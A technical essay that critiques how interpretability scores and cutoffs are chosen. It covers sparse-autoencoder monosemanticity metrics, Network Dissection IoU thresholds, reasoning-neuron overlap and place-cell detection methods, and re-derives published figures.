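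In the simple model, inflation raises all scores without changing their order. The user study fits this, because scores from the CLIP encoder agreed with the workers' choices about as often as scores from DINOv2 did. Inflation therefore mostly distorts fixed cutoffs and comparisons across encoders. A rough correction is to subtract the score of a unit that fires on everything, then divide by 1 minus that score. If the neurons' average scores are used in place of that unit's score, the SAE that averages 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP has corrected averages of 0.22 and 0.27.

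### Overlap between sets of latents

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the encoder altogether. Their score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described the similarity of two objects in terms of the features they share and the features that only one of them has. Here the objects are images and the features are the SAE's own latents. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. Let $B_n$ be the set of latents active on image $n$. For each latent, Filus and Pokuciński draw up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it and average

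$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n\setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m\setminus B_n|}$$

The two terms after the plus signs count latents active on only one of the images. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, which makes the formula the IoU of the two sets.

The reasoning behind the score is that a latent for bird wings will usually fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent will fire alongside a more varied set of latents. The score requires no labels or second network, and it takes little computing.

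The main objection to this score is that it measures how consistent a concept's surroundings are. Suppose Q is a latent for instruments, and each of four instrument photos activates four latents in total. If every photo shows a musician on a stage, any two share the latents for instruments, musicians and stages and differ in the fourth. They share three of the five latents active in either photo, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. If the photos come from a shop, a living room, a museum and a street, any two may share only Q, which is one latent of seven, and the score falls to 0.14 even though Q responds to the same concept. Latents for colours and textures will probably score low because they occur in all sorts of scenes. A latent that fires on both kettles and toasters may score well because both are found in kitchens.

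The score also depends on the SAE's sparsity. Any two images in the calculation share at least the latent under test, so if every image has $K$ active latents, the score can't fall below $1/(2K-1)$. This minimum is 0.053 for $K=10$ and 0.008 for $K=64$. Filus and Pokuciński report that their SAEs with a fixed $K$ of 10 per image score much higher than those with larger $K$, and some of that difference may come from the higher minimum.

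Faults in the SAE can also raise the score. For example, latents that fire on nearly every image add to the overlap of every pair. To check for such "degenerate co-activations", Filus and Pokuciński suggest measuring how much the activating images vary in the embedding of the model under study. This is sensible, but it means relying on an embedding again.

### Ranking texts by activation

DAME, short for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation, is Zhang and Wang's score for language models. It starts from each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

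$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on input $x$. The test then runs as follows:

1. Sort the latents by average dominance, divide them into four equal groups and sample 20 from each.
2. Show a language model the 20 texts that activate a latent most strongly, without the activation values, and have it write a one-sentence explanation.
3. Give a judge the explanation and three other texts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and have it rank them.
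4. Repeat this for 20 sets of three texts. The latent's score is the share that the judge puts in exactly the right order. Guessing would give one in six, or 17%.

Zhang and Wang argue for the first step because an ordinary average weights every latent equally, although some contribute much more activation than others. In the SAEs they examined, which have thousands of latents, the ten that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. They argue for ranking because a test based only on whether a latent fires can't detect an explanation that gets the strength wrong. They built 80 artificial cases in which a wrong explanation swapped strong and middling activations. DAME scored the correct explanation higher in all 80, while tests based on firing alone did so in at most 22.

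Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest scored 64.1%. The dominant latents scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The gap is small and reverses in two of the seven SAE designs, but it remained with a different judge and with longer explanations. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those "contributing most to model computation", but their measure doesn't establish this. Dominance is a share of the SAE's activation, and a latent with a large share may have little effect on the model's output.

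DAME probably does not measure monosemanticity as such. Its safeguard against explanations that list several concepts is a 15-word limit, but the language model's explanations averaged about 23 words, which is easily enough to name three concepts. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that predicting a latent's behaviour does not establish how many concepts the latent responds to.

The ranking questions may also cover less of a latent's activation range than the paper's main text suggests. The main text divides the whole range into high, medium and low, but in a more detailed description, the high texts rank just below the 20 used for the explanation, and the medium texts rank just below those. A typical run uses 1,600 short passages, so for a latent that fires on most of them, both groups would come from the top 4%. A judge who recognises the low text and guesses between the other two would get 50%,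 which isn't far below the averages above. The questions would be harder for latents that fire often, as dominant latents tend to. But Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing rates, and the gap remained.

Rare latents don't get a score, because a latent must fire in at least 80 passages. The 1,600 passages contain 25,600 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in a thousand would fire about 26 times. The latents that Bricken and colleagues studied are that rare or rarer, so a typical DAME run would leave them all out.

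### Where the scores disagree

Filus and Pokuciński compared their score with the MonoSemanticity score in 54 SAEs, using the model under study as the encoder. The correlation across latents ranged from 0.22 to 0.93. It was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3 and usually lower in those trained on CLIP, which they attributed to CLIP's anisotropy. Anisotropy can't be the whole explanation, because with the same CLIP encoder, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.54 for SAEs with $K=10$ and between 0.78 and 0.90 for those with $K=64$.

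For one pair of latents, the Tversky score matches the images better than the MonoSemanticity score does. The top images of the first latent mix islands with musical instruments, while those of the second mix animals, textures, boats and food. The Tversky score is 0.12 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The MonoSemanticity score is about 0.3 for both, but slightly higher for the second, whose images are more mixed.

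To see which score better predicts something useful, Filus and Pokuciński trained a simple classifier on each SAE's latents, switched off the few latents it relied on most for a class, and measured the loss of accuracy on that class. If latents are monosemantic, removing a few should do a lot of damage. These are the correlations between an SAE's average score and the damage from removing four latents:

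| Model under study | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score does better for CLIP, the most anisotropic encoder, as Filus and Pokuciński expected, but worse for BLIP2, which is also far more anisotropic than DINOv3. Each correlation is based on only 18 SAEs, and SAEs with a small $K$ tend to have both higher Tversky scores and larger losses, so sparsity could explain much of the correlation.

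Metrics that take less compute than a monosemanticity score are also poor substitutes for one. While training SAEs, researchers often track the share of dead latents, the sparsity and the reconstruction error. Zhang and Wang combined the three into one ranking of SAE configurations and compared it with DAME. The correlation was 0.71 with the scores of the most dominant latents but only 0.36 with the scores of all latents. Both correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't help find the monosemantic latents within one. Despite the 0.71 correlation, the combined ranking is a poor guide to the best SAEs, because its top ten and DAME's top ten had only one or two in common.

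Sparsity alone predicted DAME scores even less well among SAEs of the same design and width. About three of the 88 correlations between the two were significant at the 5% level, no more than would be expected by chance. But each correlation probably rests on only a few SAEs, so the tests could have missed a modest relationship.

### Ratings based on the strongest activations

The simplest approach is to ask a language model for a grade. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the 20 texts that most strongly activate a latent and asked it to describe the latent and rate it from one to five. A five means a clear pattern with no exceptions, a four allows one or two exceptions, and a three allows quite a few. A two means a broad theme without much structure, and a one means no pattern.

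This takes little compute, and it addresses monosemanticity more directly than a prediction test does, since a latent whose texts fall into five unrelated groups shouldn't get a grade of five. But the finer grades are hard to verify. When He and colleagues checked some latents by hand, they agreed that about 10% had no discernible pattern, but they didn't separate grades two to five because the differences between them were too unclear. Their check therefore supports the claim that about 90% of latents have some pattern, which is much weaker than the claim that 90% are monosemantic.

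A rating of the top 20 texts also can't detect a second meaning that appears only at weaker activations. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on 100 inputs, all about owls, and 0.2 on another 900, half about owls and half about keyboards. The top 20 are all about owls, so the latent gets a five. Yet 45% of the inputs that activate it are about keyboards, and the weak activations make up 64% of its total activation.

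The MonoSemanticity score uses the whole range, so it would reveal the problem. If two inputs on the same topic have a similarity of 0.5 and two on different topics have a similarity of 0, this latent scores 0.28, compared with 0.50 for a latent that fires only on owls. But the workers in the user study behind that score would have missed the difference, because they saw only the top 16 images.

If the claim is that a latent responds to only one concept, there is reason to measure its weak activations as well as its top ones. Defenders of top activations can cite Bricken and colleagues, who argue that weak activations affect the output less and tend to be less relevant to the latent's meaning. But activations that are less relevant to that meaning may be responses to other concepts, which is what the claim rules out. And although a single weak activation has less effect, there may be many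 more weak activations than strong ones, so their combined effect could still be large.

Ignoring weak activations can also hide differences between SAEs. He and colleagues rated 768 latents and found no significant difference between standard SAEs and TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations on each input. They acknowledge that any gain from dropping weak activations might not show in ratings of the top 20 texts.

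### Latents that miss much of their concept

The texts that activate a latent don't show which other texts should have activated it but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for these omissions. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a latent, including ten that activate it most strongly, and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This is a form of recall that doesn't rely on a written explanation of the latent, so a badly worded explanation can't distort the result.

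They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts failed to activate their latents because they didn't contain the concept. They had people compare texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 new texts that had failed to activate their latent, the raters called 79% indistinguishable from the real examples and only one unrelated. The figure was 83% for texts that had activated the latent, so texts without the concept explain few of the failures.

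One known cause is feature absorption. An SAE is trained to use few latents at a time, so a latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a more specific latent covers it. The general latent is then monosemantic in the sense that only mathematics activates it, but someone using it to find mathematical texts would miss all the algebra. The MonoSemanticity and Tversky scores can't detect this because they compare only the inputs that activate the latent.

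The 82 latents are 6% of the high-scoring group, which came from a filtered sample. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and kept 2,061. They dropped latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when their examples were cut to about 20 tokens. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler latents. The 6% therefore does not cover latents that fire rarely or depend on a long context. Even among the latents that passed these filters, average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs.

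## Setting the cutoff above which a unit counts

Tian and colleagues' count of insensitive latents falls from 82 to 23 if the cutoff is a fifth of the new texts instead of half. Most counts of interpretable units depend on a cutoff like this, and papers seldom explain why they chose theirs. Changing the cutoff nearly always changes the count, and sometimes changes which of two networks ranks higher.

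### When two networks swap places

Suppose the scores of network A's units follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Network B's scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The share of units above a cutoff $t$ is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

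| Cutoff | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 84% | 60% | A |
| 0.50 | 50% | 40% | A |
| 0.55 | 31% | 31% | neither |
| 0.60 | 16% | 23% | B |
| 0.70 | 2% | 11% | B |

The order flips at the cutoff that lies equally many standard deviations above both means:

$$t^*=\frac{\mu_A\sigma_B-\mu_B\sigma_A}{\sigma_B-\sigma_A}=\frac{0.50\times0.20-0.45\times0.10}{0.20-0.10}=0.55$$

If unit scores are normally distributed, the network with the wider spread always has a larger share of units above the cutoff once the cutoff is high enough, however low its mean. If the spreads are equal, the network with the higher mean has the larger share at every cutoff. Real score distributions are less regular, and which network has the larger share can change more than once as the cutoff rises.

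The share of units above the cutoff changes fastest where the scores are densest. Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.51 removes four percentage points of A's units, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 removes only half a point. But that half point is about a fifth of the units above 0.70, while the four points are 8% of the units above 0.50. If a paper counts only the few units with very high scores, a small change in the cutoff can therefore change its count substantially, even though the percentage of all units hardly changes.

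Reporting the mean score avoids choosing a cutoff, but the mean alone doesn't determine which network is better. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under the curve that plots the share of units above each cutoff, so it averages over lenient and strict cutoffs. If one network has the larger share at every cutoff, it also has the higher mean, and rescaling the scores with any increasing function doesn't change this. If the curves cross, which network is better depends on which cutoffs matter.

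### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

Network Dissection sets an activation threshold for each channel at the top 0.5% of its activations. Bau and colleagues enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image, mark every pixel that reaches the threshold, and compare the marked pixels with the pixel labels for each concept. They assign the channel the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU), and the channel counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

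*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, which objects to the low cutoff, adds that even the best units on display reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a unit marks a share $q$ of the pixels and a concept covers a share $p$, their IoU can't exceed the smaller share divided by the larger. To reach an IoU of $u$, the unit's precision must be at least

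$$\frac{u}{1+u}\cdot\frac{p+q}{q}$$

With $q$ at 0.5%, the cutoff of 0.04 asks for very different things depending on the size of the concept:

| Share of pixels that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

An IoU cutoff of 0.04 is lenient for small concepts and nearly unattainable for large ones. It is also further above chance than it looks, since a unit that marks pixels at random has an expected IoU of at most 0.005 for any concept. These figures are approximate because Bau and colleagues compute each IoU only over images with labels of the relevant kind, where a unit may mark more or less than 0.5% of the pixels.

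The activation threshold affects which concept a unit matches. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, varied it from the top 0.25% of activations to the top 4%. Thresholds looser than 0.5% gave more units a label for a colour, a texture or a large region, and tighter ones yielded fewer objects. At the usual threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose one both matched "brown" best. Zhou and colleagues prefer 0.5% because it reveals fine-grained concepts. That aim is sensible, but the number of object detectors then depends partly on a threshold chosen to find them.

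*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports a similar shift for 100 randomly chosen units, with thresholds as loose as the top 50%. It argues that the larger marked area can't fully explain the shift, because a larger area also overlaps more with small concepts. The arithmetic above suggests that area explains more of the shift than the paper claims. Once the marked area covers all of a small concept, enlarging the area increases only the union. If a unit marks 20% of the pixels, its IoU with a concept that covers 1% can't exceed 0.05.

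### Recounting the published units

Zhou and colleagues repeat Bau and colleagues' claim that changing the IoU cutoff doesn't change the ranking of the networks, but they don't show counts at other cutoffs. Readers can partly check this claim because MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the method, published the score of every unit in many layers. In the list for a layer called conv3, 101 of the 384 channels reach 0.04. The list rounds scores to two decimals, so readers can recount exactly only at cutoffs halfway between hundredths, such as 0.045.

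| IoU cutoff | Units that pass | Share of the layer | Textures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 181 | 47% | 49% |
| 0.035 | 124 | 32% | 55% |
| 0.04 | 101 | 26% | 56% |
| 0.045 | 84 | 22% | 60% |
| 0.055 | 57 | 15% | 67% |
| 0.075 | 29 | 8% | 79% |
| 0.095 | 13 | 3% | 100% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.035 to 0.045 removes a third of the units. The cutoff also changes what the layer appears to do. At 0.04, the units that count include 31 object detectors, for things such as grass, trees and skyscrapers, but at 0.095 only texture detectors remain.

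Human raters found more interpretable units than the method did at any of these cutoffs. In the conv3 layer of an AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found raters could confirm a description for 247 of 384 units (64%). The two layers may come from differently trained networks, and some of those units respond to concepts that the data set doesn't label. Still, it is hard to argue that a cutoff of 0.04 is too low when the method already finds far fewer units than people do.

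We can test the order with three more lists, all from MIT CSAIL. Each covers 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of a different network. We call the networks X, Y and Z.

| IoU cutoff | Units: X | Units: Y | Units: Z | Concepts: X | Concepts: Y | Concepts: Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 120 | 110 | 86 | 38 | 26 | 25 |
| 0.035 | 66 | 70 | 46 | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.04 | 48 | 60 | 37 | 21 | 16 | 13 |
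| 0.045 | 39 | 48 | 26 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| 0.055 | 26 | 28 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.065 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

If we count units, X leads Y at a cutoff of 0.025 but trails it from 0.035 up. The order is X, Y, Z at all six cutoffs if we instead count distinct concepts, as Bau and colleagues do. The lists therefore support their claim for counts of distinct concepts, though three networks are a small sample and some of the gaps are tiny. Someone who used the same cutoff but reported the share of units could not assume that the claim still held.

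### Specialised latents in sparsified networks

Two studies from 2026 report their own results at a range of cutoffs. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on two sets of artificial images, dSprites and Shapes3D. A few known factors, such as shape and size, determine each image. During training, Roy and colleagues gradually reduced the number of latents that could be active at once from 500 to 50. They call a latent specialised if its mutual information with any one factor is above 0.5. Mutual information measures how much the latent's activation reduces uncertainty about the factor.

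These are the numbers of specialised latents at other cutoffs, averaged over three training runs:

| Cutoff | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,536 | 1,313 |
| 0.3 | 2,124 | 1,165 |
| 0.5 | 555 | 592 |
| 0.7 | 29 | 145 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 50 |

In one of the runs, the count fell from about 2,553 to 6 on dSprites and from 1,192 to 48 on Shapes3D.

Roy and colleagues conclude that interpretability collapses whatever the cutoff. Even at a cutoff of 0.2, only 31% of latents are specialised on dSprites and 16% on Shapes3D. But they varied this cutoff only for networks that had already been sparsified, so these figures can't show a fall from an earlier level. Their better evidence is the share of dead latents, which rose from 1.2% to 34% on dSprites and from 4.8% to 63% on Shapes3D. When they varied the activity rate below which a latent counts as dead by a factor of 20, the final share stayed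 between 34% and 48% on dSprites and between 59% and 69% on Shapes3D, so the conclusion of collapse holds.

The comparison between the data sets is much less secure. Roy and colleagues report 1,188 specialised latents on dSprites and 328 on Shapes3D, and take this as evidence that more complex images make the collapse worse. At a cutoff of 0.7, the order reverses, and Shapes3D has five times as many specialised latents as dSprites. The share of dead latents does support their interpretation, since it is higher on Shapes3D at every setting they tried.

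Their main results and their sweep also disagree at the same cutoff of 0.5, with 1,188 against 328 in one and 555 against 592 in the other. The sweep probably used the networks after 100 further epochs of training. Over those epochs the number of specialised latents fell by 54% on dSprites and rose by 82% on Shapes3D, which would give about 546 and 597. If so, the order of the data sets depends on the length of training as well as on the cutoff. (A further table gives 328 for both data sets, which looks like a copying error.)

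### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They gave six models up to 46 tasks from these four domains. Each problem had an altered version with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two versions by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that activation. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons by intersection over union (IoU).

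| Neurons kept | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The difference is significant in every row, with p < 0.0001. Han and colleagues tested it against 10,000 random reassignments of tasks to domains, so this is about the smallest p-value the test can give. A large effect and a much smaller one would both give this p-value, so readers need the ratios too.

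Han and colleagues say the ratio falls because neurons with weaker scores are less specific to a domain and because larger sets overlap more by chance. The second reason explains little of the fall. Two random sets that each contain a share $f$ of the same pool overlap by about $f/(2-f)$ on average, which is 2.6% for the top 5%. Subtracting this from both overlaps raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the fall must therefore come from neurons that tasks in different domains share for reasons other than chance.

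The claim that tasks in the same domain share more neurons holds at every cutoff tested. The stronger claim that different domains rely on "largely distinct sets of neurons" fits the results at strict cutoffs better. At the top 5%, a task shares roughly 25% of its neurons with another task in its domain and 19% with a task in a different domain.

Looser cutoffs are harder to dismiss because the neurons they add can affect a model's answers. In one model, Han and colleagues took the neurons selected for one task and, on problems from another task, replaced their activations with those from an altered version of the same problem. With the top 0.1% of neurons, accuracy on the other task fell by 18 percentage points when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2 when they did not. With the top 5%, it fell by 43 and 17 points. The neurons between the two cutoffs, which a description based on the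 top 0.1% leaves out, thus affect the answers a great deal, but less selectively.

### Convention, percentile, chance or cost

Many researchers take a cutoff from earlier work. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) uses 0.04 for networks that read chest X-rays because Network Dissection did, and adds that the comparison between models is what matters. Following convention keeps researchers from picking the cutoff that flatters their results. But the cutoff's meaning depends on the labels. Network Dissection used outlines of everyday objects, among other labels, while part of the X-ray study used boxes around eight kinds of disease, and the size of those boxes changes what an IoU of 0.04 requires. Comparing models helps only if their curves of count against cutoff don't cross, and a count at one cutoff can't show whether they do.

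A percentile cutoff, such as the top 0.1% in the study by Han and colleagues, makes sets of units from different tasks or models comparable in size. It also suits a researcher who has time to inspect only the 50 highest-scoring units. It can't support a claim about how many units are interpretable, because the researcher has fixed that number in advance and would get the same percentage from a network with random weights.

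Researchers can use shuffled data to set a cutoff based on chance, as is common in studies of place cells and grid cells. They shuffle the activations relative to the labels, recompute every score, and set the cutoff so that only, say, 5% of shuffled units pass. Each shuffled unit's score must come from its best-matching concept, as it does for the real units. Network Dissection has 1,197 concepts, so a separate 5% test for each would give a unit about 60 matches by chance on average.

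Passing such a cutoff shows only that a score is not due to chance, and even a weak score can pass when there is a lot of data. For a correlation across $n$ independent inputs, the 5% cutoff is about $1.64/\sqrt n$, which is 0.16 for 100 inputs and 0.016 for 10,000. A correlation of 0.02 would therefore pass with 10,000 inputs, but hardly anyone would call a unit interpretable because of it. The weaker of the Boltz-1 study's two cutoffs has the same limitation, because it tests only whether the judge does better than guessing.

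The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. Judging by its address, one MIT CSAIL list comes from a layer in which a random rotation has mixed the units. In that layer, 49 of 384 units (13%) still pass 0.04, so a cutoff that let through only 5% of the rotated units would have to be higher. It would also have to vary by concept, because no rotated unit scores above 0.06 for an object, but one scores 0.17 for the texture "grid".

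Units that pass a higher cutoff may still cover few concepts. Another MIT CSAIL list appears to describe a network after 1,108 training steps. In that list, 166 of 384 units pass a cutoff of 0.04, but they cover 20 concepts, and at least 18 of those units are grass detectors with an IoU of 0.10 or more.

If someone is going to act on the selected units, the cutoff should reflect the cost of mistakes. Including a unit is worthwhile if the probability that it is a real detector, given its score, exceeds

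$$\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $c_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of including a unit that isn't a real detector and $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of leaving out one that is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 units are real detectors, with scores that average 0.6, and the other 900 average 0.3. Both groups have normal scores with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Cost of a false inclusion | Best cutoff | Real detectors included | Others included | Share of units that pass |
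|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of the cost of a miss | 0.45 | 94 | 64 | 16% |
| the same as a miss | 0.52 | 78 | 12 | 9% |
| ten times the cost of a miss | 0.60 | 50 | 1 | 5% |

The low cutoff suits a researcher who will check every candidate by hand, and the high one suits someone who will build a monitor on the units without checking them. But none of the three percentages equals the true share of 10%. The calculation also requires knowing how real detectors and other units score, which usually requires data with known answers.

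A paper that only describes a network doesn't need to choose a cutoff. It can plot the share of units above every possible cutoff and publish the scores themselves, preferably with more than two decimals. Readers can then apply their own cutoff and see whether two networks' curves cross. If the paper needs a headline, it can give a count and the range of cutoffs over which the comparison holds, such as "A leads at every cutoff below 0.55". But the plot varies only the last cutoff a researcher sets. For Network Dissection, a full curve of IoU scores would still depend on marking the top 0.5% of activations, so a thorough report would also include curves for a few other activation thresholds.

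## Deciding which units are cleanly tuned: place cells and grid cells

Neuroscientists chose scores and cutoffs for single neurons long before anyone applied them to artificial networks. One well-studied case is neurons that respond to an animal's location. To describe such a neuron, researchers divide the animal's surroundings into small bins and average the neuron's activity in each one. The result is a tuning curve for a straight track or a two-dimensional rate map for an open floor.

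A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires mainly when the animal is in one or a few spots, called place fields. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a regular lattice across the whole floor, each with six equally distant neighbours. Many real neurons fit these descriptions much less neatly, so researchers need a rule for which ones count as place cells or grid cells.

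### Bits per spike

The most common score for place cells in rodents is spatial information:

$$I=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}\,\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of time the animal spends in bin $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the neuron's firing rate there, and $\bar\lambda$ is its average rate. The score is measured in bits per spike and is 0 for a neuron that fires equally everywhere.

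If a neuron fires at a constant rate on a share $a$ of the track and is silent on the rest, it scores $\log_2(1/a)$. Rodent studies often set the cutoff between 0.25 and 0.5. This neuron reaches 0.25 if it is silent on 16% of the track, and 0.5 if silent on 29%. Neither cutoff requires a compact place field, and many studies add other requirements, such as a field that stays in the same spot.

Background firing lowers the score a lot. A neuron that fires 10 times a second on a tenth of the track and once a second elsewhere scores 0.82 bits. Adding five spikes a second everywhere cuts this to 0.09, although the neuron still fires nine more spikes a second inside its field than outside it. The score is also unreliable for neurons that rarely fire. On a track with 50 equally visited bins, a neuron that fires a single spike scores $\log_2 50$, or 5.6 bits, wherever the spike falls.

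### Four ways to find place cells

In *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021) compared four detection methods. They first simulated populations of 20 place cells and 80 noise-only cells, using the real movements of mice in a virtual corridor. They then applied the methods to their own recordings from four mice. In the table, sensitivity is the share of simulated place cells that a method finds, and specificity is the share of the other cells that it rejects.

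| Method | What a cell must show | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cells that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | spatial information in the top 5% of values from its own shuffled data | 1.00 | 0.95 | 47.0% |
| Peak | highest point of its tuning curve in the top 1% of values from its own shuffled data | 1.00 | 0.99 | 34.5% |
| Stability | tuning curves from the two halves of the session match better than 95% of pairings with other cells | 1.00 | 0.76 (at 100 laps) | 16.5% |
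| Combination | a field of 20 to 120 cm, four times as active as the rest of the track, with activity on at least a fifth of laps, which under 5% of its shuffles also show | 0.79 | 1.00 | 3.9% |

These sensitivities are for clean, reliable cells. The first three methods become less sensitive when a cell's field moves around a lot or is missing on most laps. The stricter Combination method misses more than half of the simulated place cells if the mouse runs only ten laps, so mice that run less could appear to have fewer place cells.

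With a specificity of 0.76, the Stability method would accept about 19 of the 80 non-place cells along with the 20 place cells, so about half of the cells it selects would be false positives. The same calculation gives 17% for the Information method and 4% for the Peak method. Grijseels and colleagues write that up to 23% of the cells the Stability method identifies would be false positives, but that is roughly the share of non-place cells that it accepts.

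The Stability method accepted too many simulated cells as place cells, so Grijseels and colleagues expected it to find more place cells than the Peak method in real data, but it found about half as many. This was mainly because some real cells gained, lost or moved their fields during the session, which the simulated cells did not do systematically. Comparing odd laps with even laps, instead of the first half of the session with the second, should largely avoid this problem.

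The Combination method's low count had another cause, its shuffling, which cuts the recording into chunks and rearranges them. The Peak method instead shifts the whole recording in time. When Grijseels and colleagues switched the Combination method to the Peak method's shuffling and kept its other criteria, the share of cells that passed rose from 3.9% to 14.8%.

### Do the methods find the same cells?

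Only 1.1% of the real cells passed all four methods. Grijseels and colleagues conclude that the methods identify largely independent populations, apart from the Peak and Information methods. The last column below shows the overlap expected if the two methods in each pair were independent, calculated by multiplying the shares of cells that passed each one.

| Pair of methods | Cells that pass both | Expected if unrelated |
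|---|---|---|
| Peak and Information | 28.7% | 16.2% |
| Stability and Information | 12.8% | 7.8% |
| Peak and Stability | 11.1% | 5.7% |
| Information and Combination | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Peak and Combination | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Stability and Combination | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Every pair of methods overlaps more than expected, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Only the first difference was statistically significant, but with eight recording sessions the tests could easily have missed the others. Some of the excess may come from sessions in which every method found more cells. About 70% of the cells that passed the Combination method also passed the Peak method, so "independent" is probably too strong. Still, the choice of method matters a great deal for anyone who studies the selected cells, because only 28% of the cells that passed either the Peak or the Stability method passed both.

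Grijseels and colleagues recommend the Peak method for most experiments. It had high sensitivity and specificity in the simulations, and it still performed well when they varied the number of laps and the width of the field. It also doesn't assume that every cell carrying spatial information is a place cell. For example, a neuron whose activity climbs steadily along the track carries plenty of spatial information but has no distinct field. The Peak method also rejected cells that fire in a different spot on each lap more readily than the Information method did, and such cells hardly fit the idea of a place cell.

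Its higher specificity is a weaker argument for it. The specificities of 0.99 and 0.95 simply reflect the 1% and 5% shuffle cutoffs, as Grijseels and colleagues partly acknowledge, and the Information method would also reach about 0.99 with a 1% cutoff. The stricter cutoff probably also explains some of the gap between 47.0% and 34.5% in the real data.

### From 10.1% to 0.34% of human neurons

Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, reanalysed recordings from rats running along a track and from epilepsy patients as a computer moved them along a virtual track. In the human data, 10.1% of units exceeded 0.25 bits per spike of spatial information, but only 0.34% exceeded 0.5. Both cutoffs are common in rodent studies, yet the lower one gives about 30 times as many human place cells. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.25 to include a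 broader range of human neurons. That is reasonable for exploring the data, but it makes 10.1% a poor estimate of how common place cells are.

Human studies usually rely on analysis of variance (ANOVA) instead. Its F-statistic divides the variation in firing between locations by the variation between repeated passes through the same location. To see what each statistic rewards, Zhang and colleagues simulated neurons and changed one property at a time:

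| Change to the simulated neuron | Spatial information | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| higher peak firing rate | rises | rises |
| higher background firing | falls steadily | falls at first, then levels off |
| more noise on each pass | falls slowly | falls sharply |
| field moves between passes | hardly changes | falls quickly |
| field missing on some passes | hardly changes | falls steeply |

Spatial information is higher when a unit's activity differs sharply between locations, while the F-statistic is higher when its activity at each location is consistent. With 50 bins, spatial information peaks when the field's standard deviation is 2 or 3 bins, while the F-statistic peaks at 6 to 8 bins.

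Even so, the method of setting the cutoff made more difference in the real data than the choice of statistic. Zhang and colleagues applied spatial information with both a fixed cutoff of 0.25 and a permutation test (a 5% cutoff from 1,000 shuffles of each neuron). They always used a permutation test for ANOVA.

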